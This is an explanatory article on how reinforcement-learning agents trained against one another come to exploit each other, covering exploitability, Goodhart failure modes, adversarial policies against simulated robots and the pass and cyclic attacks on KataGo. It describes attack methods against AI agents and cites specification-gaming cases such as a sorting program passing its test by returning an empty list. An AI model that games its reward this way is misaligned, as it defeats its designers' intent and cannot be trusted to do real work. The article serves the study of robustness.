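# How AI agents trained against one another learn to exploit each other

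## What it means for one trained agent to exploit another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, receives observations from an environment, chooses actions, and collects a numerical reward that depends on what happens next. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, and in current systems the policy is usually a neural network. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms also count later rewards for less, so that the quantity to maximize is

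$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The formula has no term for other agents. When a second learner is added to the environment, each agent's reward depends on what the other does. Because the other agent is also changing, an action that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later. In a competition, the two agents' rewards also conflict, so each agent partly learns what the other does badly. This kind of training has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker. It is hard to know when the resulting policies will perform well against new opponents and when they will win only against the opponents they met in training.

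### Self-play, and the games agents play

An agent's opponents usually come from self-play, in which it trains against current or past copies of its own policy. The opponents improve as the agent does, and developers don't need records of human play. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, this way. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the program played 80 percent of its training games against its newest version and 20 percent against older ones. The older versions were included because an agent that needs only a few tricks to beat its immediate predecessor may forget how to play against other opponents.

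When the two sides have different jobs, a copy of an agent can't serve as its opponent, so trainers alternate which agent learns. They freeze one agent's policy while the other adapts to it, then swap. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this procedure and its well-known faults, which are overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past ones.

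What "beating" an opponent means depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive, or general-sum, game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which two prisoners each serve 2 years if both lie and 7 if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar 8. Their combined sentence ranges from 4 to 14 years, so they can gain by cooperating, but each can also gain at the other's expense.

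A best response is the policy that does best against a given, fixed opponent. Confessing is the best response both to a liar (1 year instead of 2) and to a confessor (7 instead of 8). Two confessors are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own policy, even though both would be much better off if both lied. An equilibrium in a mixed-motive game can thus be a bad outcome for the players. Most of the theory of exploitation starts with two-player zero-sum games because an equilibrium policy there guarantees a player a minimum expected payoff against any opponent.

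### Exploitability

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, $v^*$, the average payoff that the first player can secure whatever the opponent does. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the exploitability of a policy as the difference between that value and the policy's worst-case payoff. Writing $u(\pi,\pi')$ for the average payoff of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\pi'$,

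$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} u(\pi,\pi').$$

The opponent that achieves the minimum is the best response. Exploitability is how much more than the game's value it wins.

Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The value is 0, and the equilibrium policy is to play each move a third of the time. Now consider a player that chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent with three fixed moves to try will find:

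| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

The best response is to always play paper, which beats the rock-heavy player by an average of 0.25 per game, so that player's exploitability is 0.25. A player that always chose rock would lose every game to paper and have an exploitability of 1.

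A learner can come to favour rock by training against an opponent that plays scissors half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Rock earns 0.25 per game against that opponent, more than either alternative, so a learner that follows its reward will drift towards rock. With the half-rock mix, it wins 0.0625 per game. It has correctly learned its training partner's bias, but it would lose four times that much per game to an opponent it never trained against, one that always plays paper. That opponent can be exploited too, because it loses every game to constant scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, a pattern called non-transitivity, so no ranking of the three predicts which move wins.

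The equilibrium player breaks even against every opponent, including one that always chooses rock, although always choosing paper would win a point every game. To exploit a weakness like this, a policy has to favor some moves over others.

Definitions of exploitability vary slightly. Some papers, such as *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), average the figure over both players. If one player uses the rock-heavy mix and the other uses the equilibrium mix, the average is 0.125.

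Anyone can find the best response in rock-paper-scissors by inspection, but an exact calculation for a large game is usually impractical because it has to cover the whole tree of possible games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) puts the number of decision points at roughly $10^{14}$ for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, which is barely feasible, and around $10^{160}$ for the no-limit version, which is infeasible. The paper instead trains an agent to approximate the best response. Once one agent's policy is frozen, it is part of the environment, so the other agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Researchers have trained adversaries against simulated robots on the same principle. A win by the trained opponent demonstrates a weakness, but the result is only a lower bound on how exploitable the frozen agent is, because an opponent that fails may have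 needed longer training.

Timbers and colleagues also show that an ordinary match can reveal little about how exploitable an agent is. They trained an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, using a standard algorithm that is not designed to reach equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 per game to an opponent computed by a method that does approach equilibrium, which suggests a mediocre player. But a true best response would have won about 2.4 per game against it, averaged over the two seats, making the agent slightly more exploitable than one that picks its moves at random.

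Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. A superb chess program that one obscure line of play can beat has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on the first move, because each loses every game to its best response. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training an opponent needs before it finds the winning line. That may be more useful for a deployed system, because it helps indicate who could find the weakness and with what resources.

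### Adversarial misalignment

Exploitability measures the size of a loss but not its cause. Research on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody optimizes for it, offers an account of the cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this happens and uses the term "adversarial misalignment" for cases where a second actor knows which measure the first will use and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant had regulators and the people they regulate in mind. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018 preprint; journal article 2019) applies the idea to interacting AI systems and lists it as one of five failure modes.

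The first of the five is accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Manheim's example is a pair of simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other and priced an unremarkable biology book at tens of millions of dollars. The second, coordination failure, is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible, as when scientists who would all benefit from one another's work spend their effort competing for the same grants. The third is adversarial misalignment. In the fourth, input spoofing and filtering, opponents feed a victim false evidence or hide true evidence from it. Fake product reviews are a common example. In the fifth, goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer that the victim runs on or relies on, and directly changes the victim's reward, inputs or outputs.

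In adversarial misalignment the opponent need neither forge evidence nor break into anything. The victim's picture of what others can do to the system has gaps, and the opponent, which has a model of the victim, steers towards the cases that fall into them. Manheim mentions chess engines that choose the openings in which a particular opponent is weakest, and traders who start a price movement in order to profit from those who follow it. (The article's list calls this mode "adversarial optimization"; its abstract and discussion say "adversarial misalignment".)

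The boundaries between the modes are not sharp. An earlier draft of the list, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, classified discovering quirks in a victim's goal function as goal co-option, but the article moved it to adversarial misalignment.

Manheim argues that such failures are unavoidable in complex enough systems, because every model simplifies and many learning systems treat the other agents as noise or ignore them. But an incomplete model causes failures only when the policy's success depends on it. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random with equal probability has no model of its opponent and cannot lose on average. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium policy like this, which guarantees at least the game's value on average against any opponent, though that value is a loss if the game favours the other side. In games the size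 of Go, however, nobody can compute the equilibrium policy, and a trained network is an approximation fitted to the positions that came up in training. Manheim's argument does apply there, though it doesn't establish how large the weaknesses are or how hard they are to find.

Two toy models illustrate the mechanism. Each agent has a true goal $G$, but it optimizes a metric $M$ because $M$ is what it can measure. $V$ stands for the victim and $O$ for the opponent.

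In the first, goal poisoning, the victim wants a high true value $x$ and sees only a noisy measurement $X$, drawn from a normal distribution centred on $x$. The spread of the noise depends on a second quantity, $y$. The opponent wants $x$ to be low, and it sees both $X$ and $y$:

$$G_V = x,\quad M_V = X \sim \text{normal}(x,\sigma^2(y)),\qquad G_O = -x,\quad M_O = (X,y).$$

Suppose the victim always picks the option with the highest measured value. One honest option is worth 3 and is measured without noise. The opponent adds ten options that are each worth 0, and their measurements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The measurements are unbiased, and the opponent has falsified nothing. But the largest of ten such draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking worthless option measures about 7.7 on average, compared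 with 3 for the honest option.

If a single measurement stays below some level with probability $F$, all $n$ measurements stay below that level with probability $F^n$ (Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). A single measurement stays below 3, the value of the honest option, with probability 0.7257, so all ten do with probability $0.7257^{10}$, or about 0.04. The victim therefore takes a worthless option about 96 percent of the time and gets 0.12 on average when it could have had 3.

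| Worthless options | Standard deviation of noise | Best-looking one shows, on average | Chance it beats the honest option | Victim's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 27% | 2.18 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.2 | 62% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.7 | 96% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.1 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 1% | 2.96 |

The opponent can change both the number of options and the noise, but even ten options do almost no harm when there is little noise. Manheim's opponent has a further advantage because it also sees the measurements and could offer only the option that happened to measure high.

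Even without an opponent, anyone who picks the best-looking of several noisy options should expect disappointment. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed combining each measurement with a prior estimate. Suppose the victim knew the noise and assumed that true values scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. It would then multiply each noisy measurement by $4/(4+25)$, or about 0.14. The 7.7 would shrink to about 1.1, and the genuine 3 would win nearly every time. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those probabilities. This objection is stronger when there is an opponent, because the opponent can change the population of options to which the prior was fitted.

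El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimizing a metric is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the metric and the goal, and that harm is more likely when the tail is long. An opponent that controls $y$ has some control over that gap.

The second toy model, optimization theft, is stranger. Manheim adapted it from the earlier work with Garrabrant:

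$$M_V = G_V + X,\qquad M_O = G_O \cdot X.$$

The victim's metric is its goal plus some irrelevant feature $X$. The opponent sees this and selects for its own goal multiplied by $X$. For example, a search engine might rank pages by quality plus length, which is unrelated to quality, while an advertiser publishes long pages full of its advertising and short pages with none. If both factors are measured relative to their averages, their product is high when both are high or both are low, so the pages alone don't benefit the advertiser on average. They benefit it once the search engine promotes the long pages, which carry the advertising, and discards the short ones.

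If $G_V$, $G_O$ and $X$ are independent, the covariance between the opponent's goal and its metric is the mean of $X$ times the variance of $G_O$. When $X$ averages 0, the covariance is also 0, and the opponent's metric looks pointless. (Manheim allows $X$ any mean, but the result needs a mean of 0.) Now suppose all three quantities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the victim keeps the top tenth of cases by its own metric. Among those cases, $X$ averages about 1.24, and the correlation between the opponent's goal and metric rises from 0 to about 0.85. All of the rise comes from the victim's selection. Manheim calls the opponent's metric "purely parasitic", and it would be hard to spot by studying the opponent alone.

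### Two failures that are easy to confuse

When one trained agent beats another in a way that surprises its developers, two quite different things may have gone wrong.

The victim fails in the way Manheim describes, doing badly by its own goal because its model of the other agents is incomplete. Self-play can hide this failure for a long time, since both sides share the same gaps and training games may never expose them. Manheim adds that self-play may even reinforce such errors, because the faulty model helps produce the feedback the agent learns from.

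The winning agent's failure is earning its reward in a way its designers did not want. AI safety researchers call this specification gaming. It can happen without an opponent, and Manheim's introduction gives several single-agent cases, including a robot arm that moves the table instead of the object on it and a program that passes a sorting test by returning an empty list. Competition adds new ways to do this, because an agent can also collect reward from another agent's mistakes.

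Either failure can occur alone. When researchers train an adversary to beat a fixed policy, the adversary does what they asked and only the victim fails. Both failures occur together if a trading program whose owners wanted honest trading learns to start false price movements and profit from the programs that follow them. Repairing the victim requires a policy that does better against a wider range of opponents, whereas repairing a winner that games its reward requires a better reward. Manheim observes that satisficing, or settling for a good enough result instead of the maximum, can help keep an agent from exploiting others but does not protect it from being exploited.

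A bluff in poker is neither failure, although it is deceptive and may cost the other player money. Suppose the pot holds one chip, and a player is equally likely to have a hand that is sure to win or a worthless one. The player can bet one more chip, and does so with every winning hand and half of the worthless ones, so a third of the bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins two chips a third of the time and loses one chip the rest of the time, which averages zero, the same as folding. If the opponent calls half the time, a bluff also averages zero, the same as giving up. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium that includes bluffing. The opponent will sometimes fold the better hand while playing perfectly well, and the bluffer is playing the game its designers set. (Deception learned by language models may be more concerning.) If the opponent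 instead folds 70 percent of the time, each bluff earns 0.4 chips on average, and a best response exploits this weakness by bluffing more often.

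## Training an opponent to beat a fixed agent

A trained opponent can approximate the best response to a neural network that controls a simulated robot, just as it can for a poker program. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents against robots that had learned by self-play, and many later attacks use the same set-up.

### How freezing the victim removes a player

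At each step of a two-player game, the adversary chooses an action $a_\alpha$ and the victim chooses an action $a_v$. The environment's transition function $T$ then determines the next state $s'$, and the adversary receives a reward $R_\alpha$.

A frozen victim gives the same probabilities to the same actions whenever it meets the same state. The adversary can therefore treat the victim's move as one more random event in the environment:

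$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,s')=R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_v,s'),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s).$$

The transition and reward functions now include the victim's policy $\pi_v$, so the adversary faces a single-agent problem. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the policy that maximizes the adversary's discounted reward. Against the frozen rock-heavy player of rock-paper-scissors, the adversary has three actions with fixed expected rewards, and a learner that tries each one often enough will settle on paper.

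The attacker needs a victim that stays fixed and that it can play against millions of times. It doesn't need access to the victim's weights or internal workings, and because it learns from experience, it doesn't need to know the rules that govern the environment either. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed victim by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. The need for millions of games is more demanding. An attacker who can buy or copy the system can practise in private, but one who must play against a live service may face limits on the number of games.

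The attacker is also limited to acting in the environment it shares with the victim. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents altered the victim's input directly, for example by adding faint noise to a camera image. A pedestrian can't edit a self-driving car's camera images, but can change what the camera records by standing or moving in certain ways.

### Robots that win lying down

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from a set of policies that an earlier project had trained and released. Those policies had learned in pairs, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. The experiment covered four games in a physics simulator:

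- **You Shall Not Pass:** a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line, and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- **Kick and Defend:** one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal.
- **Sumo Humans:** two humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other falls wins.
- **Sumo Ants:** the same contest between four-legged bodies.

Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 percent as many as its victim. It got a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or tie, with no hints about how to play. Training one took around eight hours on four processor cores.

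In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which usually copes with an upright blocker, falls over without being touched. The adversary wins 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the normal blocker. The goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also wins without standing.

An adversary in Sumo Humans loses if it falls, so it can't use this trick. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games against the other two victims, less than ordinary trained opponents did. Adversaries did poorly in Sumo Ants.

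### Why the victims lose

The blocker on the ground might simply be an obstacle. To check, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its observations of the blocker's position with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing about the adversary. The runner's win rates were:

| | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that sees the blocker | 53% | 14% |
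| Masked runner | 22% | 99% |

The runner wins 31 percentage points more often when it can see a normal blocker, as one would expect, but 85 points less often when it can see the adversary. The adversary's body is therefore not much of an obstacle, and the adversary wins because of how the runner's network responds to seeing it. An ideal reasoner with a correct model of the situation would never do worse on average with more information. The runner's network had learned to use the blocker's position in a way that worked against the blockers it had met but failed against the adversary, which is the sort of gap Manheim's account of adversarial misalignment describes.

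The table also shows non-transitivity in a game where one might expect better players to beat worse ones. The normal blocker beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary, which beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker. As in rock-paper-scissors, the runner could protect itself by mixing strategies at random. If it ignored the blocker's position in a randomly chosen third of its games, it would win between 42 and 43 percent of games against either blocker. However, a new adversary could train against this mixture.

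Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would do as well as the adversary, using one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo contests, so unfamiliarity alone does not defeat those victims. In Kick and Defend they won 30 to 50 percent, so some of the adversary's success there may be because the kicker is bad at handling anything unfamiliar.

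The evidence from inside the network is harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues recorded the victims' activations, the numbers passed between layers, and fitted a statistical model to those recorded against a normal opponent. Under that model, the activations recorded against the adversary were the least likely. But those recorded against a random opponent were only slightly more likely, and that opponent almost never won in three of the four games. Unusual activations therefore can't be enough to cause this kind of failure, though they may be necessary for it.

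Gleave and colleagues also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what it observes. The victim observes the opponent's joint positions, which take 24 numbers to describe for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. The adversary won far less often in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans, which fits this idea and matches results on image classifiers. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple than a two-legged one, so comparing the two games can't distinguish between these explanations.

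### Retraining the victim

The obvious fix is to train the victim against the adversary. In the game You Shall Not Pass, training the runner this way cut the adversary's win rate to around 10 percent. However, a runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both, chosen at random, did better, but the normal blocker still beat it 57 percent of the time, about ten percentage points more often than before this training.

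Gleave and colleagues then froze each retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, and they also beat the original runner. They used a different method, lying flat on the ground and tripping the victim. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging because the retrained runners seemed to have lost the original weakness and forced the attacker to make physical contact. They suggested longer training against a growing population of opponents.

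Later results on retraining are mixed. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) retrained victims from the same games against a mixture of normal opponents and stronger adversaries. The runner's win rate against the normal blocker rose from 62 to 72 percent, and the kicker's against the normal goalkeeper rose from 71 to 87 percent, so making a victim more robust need not weaken its play against normal opponents. In those two games, the retrained victims also won about 90 percent of the time against the adversary they had trained against, although a new attack would be a harder test. In Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, they won only 41 and 20 percent of games against that adversary and drew most of the rest.

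*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies adversaries that share the victim's environment but are not its direct opponents. It reports that PATROL, an existing defence, works in a two-agent zero-sum game if the defender knows the attacker's policy in advance, but that robustness falls sharply when the attackers retrain and their number changes.

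### Attackers that see more of the victim, or less

A developer looking for faults in its own agent can let an adversary see the agent's internal state as well as play against it. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2023) gave adversaries this access at every step. The adversary could see the probabilities of the victim's next actions, its estimate of how well the game was going, and its activations. The action probabilities help the adversary predict what the victim will do next. Because the two sides have opposing goals, the adversary can also reverse the sign of the victim's estimate to learn its own prospects faster.

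The test used 20 victims in a simulated football game, each trained for 50 million timesteps. Adversaries with access to the victim's activations did as well after 5 million timesteps as adversaries without access did after 50 million, and they went on to do better. Access is therefore most useful when games against the victim are slow or expensive to run.

Bui and colleagues obtained part of this advantage from the outside. They trained a second network to imitate the victim from its past games, and gave the adversary that network's prediction of the victim's next move. In their tests, the adversary's win rate rose from 48 percent with the method of Gleave and colleagues to 89 percent in Kick and Defend, from 56 to 67 percent in You Shall Not Pass, and from 22 to 72 percent in Sumo Humans. (Their sumo figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because they describe a wrestler that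 falls untouched as drawing, whereas Gleave and colleagues counted it as losing.)

Some adversaries hardly need to see the victim. When Bui and colleagues hid the runner from an adversary trained by the older method in You Shall Not Pass, its win rate fell only from 56 percent to 48 percent. Much of its strategy was evidently a posture that didn't depend on what the runner did. But in Sumo Humans, the same test reduced the win rate of the older method's adversary from 22 percent to zero.

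*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studied restricted views more systematically, in a chase where a team of slow predators hunts faster prey. The predators were the victims, and the attacker controlled the prey. The attack trains a separate policy for each number of predators the prey can currently see, and shares training data between similar situations because some are rare. Under three kinds of restriction, the predators' performance fell to between 52 and 59 percent of its baseline, and the attack worked even when the prey saw no predators.

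But that baseline is easy to beat, because its prey moved at a fixed speed in a fixed direction and changed course only after a collision. The adversarial prey mostly raced to the edge of the map, which would make them hard for any slower pursuer to catch, so their success isn't clear evidence of a flaw in these particular predators. A better comparison is with prey trained by ordinary self-play, which Ma and colleagues' adversaries outperformed in nearly every setting.

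The attack needs a further change when the agents are partners. If two agents share a reward, an adversary trained to minimize the victim's reward can just refuse to work, and no policy the victim might learn would help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, rule this out by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner:

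$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} u_v(\pi_v,\pi_\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\alpha\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some }\pi',$$

where $u_v$ is the victim's expected reward and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. In a zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, since the worst opponent for the victim is already a best response to it.

To enforce the constraint, Lauffer and colleagues add a helper agent, the manipulator, which plays with the adversary in a separate copy of the game. The adversary learns only to do well with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to teach it habits that will work badly with the victim. They tried this on an agent trained by self-play for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. It had learned to expect both cooks to circle the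 kitchen clockwise, but the adversary went counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Going counterclockwise is a sensible way to cook, so a new partner could do it with no hostile intent.

### What a trained adversary can and cannot prove

An adversary's results put a floor under the victim's exploitability. For any adversary $\pi_\alpha$,

$$v^*-u(\pi_v,\pi_\alpha)\;\le\; v^*-\min_{\pi'}u(\pi_v,\pi')=\text{exploitability}(\pi_v),$$

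because no opponent can hold the victim below its worst case.

The value of You Shall Not Pass, $v$, is the percentage of games that a perfect runner would win against a perfect blocker. Nobody knows $v$, but the experiment still gives a lower bound on the combined exploitability of the original runner and blocker. The runner wins only 14 percent of games against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least $v-14$ points. It wins 53 percent against the original blocker, so the blocker's exploitability is at least $53-v$ points. Adding the two cancels $v$, so the pair's exploitabilities sum to at least 39 points. Hundreds of millions of steps of self-play had therefore not brought the two policies close to an equilibrium, although the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes to the total.

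An attack's success gives only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, and that bound can be far below the true value. Bui and colleagues achieved higher win rates against the same released policies, so the weaker attack had missed much of their exploitability. Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall directly, using simple poker players whose exact exploitability they could calculate. In two-player Texas Hold'em with restricted bet sizes, they compared a learned best response with an older method built on poker-specific assumptions, and neither was reliably stronger. Against a player that always calls, the learned response found only 69 percent of the available winnings, while the older method found 99 percent. Against a player that acts at random, the learned response found 99 percent and the older method 65 percent.

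*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a similar check on a small two-bidder auction game. Naboulsi mixed an equilibrium policy with random bidding in different proportions, which produced policies of known exploitability, and trained best responses against each.

| Exact exploitability | Estimate from trained best responses |
|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 0.043 | 0.039 |
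| 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.0037 | 0.001 |

The estimate is accurate for large weaknesses but too low for those below about 0.04. That threshold rose to about 0.10 when each bidder held three pieces of private information instead of one. In a version of the game too large for exact calculation, the same procedure found no profitable response to the trained policies. Naboulsi rightly presents this result as a lower bound on their weakness, not as proof of equilibrium. The calibration may also make the method look better than it is, because random bidding spreads mistakes over every situation in the game, so a learner soon finds them. A policy that plays badly only in one rare position would be a harder test.

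One partial remedy is to attack in several ways and keep the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with games of up to thousands of agents, trains three best responses with different algorithms and reports the strongest. The choice of attack can determine whether an agent looks robust. Lauffer and colleagues tested a self-play agent in a coin-collecting game where partners couldn't see each other's positions. It earned 0.98 in training and 0.96 against the kind of adversary that had defeated the Overcooked agent. When they searched instead for partners with whom another agent did well but this one did badly, its reward fell to 0.16.

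An attack may also fail because the adversary never gets a first win to learn from. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against successive versions of a chess program. It learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 batches of training data but not the versions saved after 100,000 or more. They think the adversary, which began with random play, never won against the later versions and so received no reward. The finished program couldn't beat Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, above level 5 of its strength settings, so the attack failed even though opponents that could match the program already existed.

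Starting with a competent adversary can avoid this problem. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon battles, trained adversaries against the highest-rated agent in each of four versions of the task, which differed in how many teams an agent had to handle. Each adversary started as a policy that had learned to imitate human players. After 3 million training steps, the adversaries won about 100 percent of games against all four agents. An agent from the same project had won matches against a player who had qualified for the Pokémon world championships, although strong human players could also adapt and beat it after enough consecutive games.

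## Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs and attempts to repair them

The robots in the wrestling and penalty-kick games were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from generally poor play. Go is a better test of whether skill brings robustness, because its best programs are far stronger than any human and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and won more than 97 percent of games against it at superhuman settings.

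Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search plays like a weak professional.

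The search builds a tree of future positions, one position at a time. To decide where to add the next one, it walks down the tree from the current position. On KataGo's turns it follows the move $c$ with the highest score

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)},$$

where $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after move $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability that the network gives the move, $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined after it, $N$ is the number examined from this point of the tree onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns the search applies the same rule from the other side. When it stops, KataGo usually plays the move with the most examined positions beneath it.

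Each walk down the search tree is called a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at about 128 visits per move and is far stronger than them at 4,096.

KataGo learns by self-play. Its network learns to predict which moves the search preferred and who won. Better predictions improve the search, which then produces better training data.

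### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, as in the robot experiments, and trained an adversary with its own network and search to attack it. In their method, called victim-play, the adversary learns only from its own moves, rather than from both sides' moves as in self-play, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

They also had to change the search, because an ordinary search uses the searcher's own network to predict the opponent's replies, and KataGo's replies come from a different network. In the new search, the adversary chooses its own moves by the usual rule and draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy. A line of play that works only because KataGo answers it badly can therefore score well, although a search that assumed good answers would reject it. The attacker has to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but doesn't need to see its weights.

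This prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's whole search at each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so most of the experiments used the less accurate method.

An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to the finished KataGo. The chess attack by Timbers and colleagues seems to have failed because of the same problem. Wang and colleagues therefore began with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the newest network, they raised KataGo's number of visits step by step.

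### The pass attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are "dead", meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these experiments omit most of this removal, so a stray enemy stone can stop an area from counting as a player's territory.

The first adversary took one corner and scattered weak stones through the much larger area KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured them but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and its corner counted as territory while most of KataGo's area did not.

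This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 GPU, a data-centre processor, which is 0.13 percent of the GPU time used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and its network always estimated a chance of winning above 99.5 percent after KataGo's last move.

Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo's training included these rules, that the network receives the rules in force as an input, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play. This is their reply to the possible objection that KataGo was following human custom and had won by any sensible count. However, a small amount of search was enough to protect KataGo. With 8 visits per move it lost only 15 percent of games to the standard version of the attack, and with 32 the attack no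 longer worked.

The researchers then wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so both players should pass, but the patched program can't. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

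### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program. The new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14 percent of their estimate for KataGo, and found a weakness unrelated to passing.

The adversary begins by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could still rescue its stones, for example by capturing the small group in the middle, and a person who had played for a few months might well see how. But KataGo plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the entire ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance stays above 99 percent for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

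The results against KataGo without the patch were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If the players swap colours from game to game, neither has an advantage, and each would win 50 percent of the time under perfect play. KataGo lost 97 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

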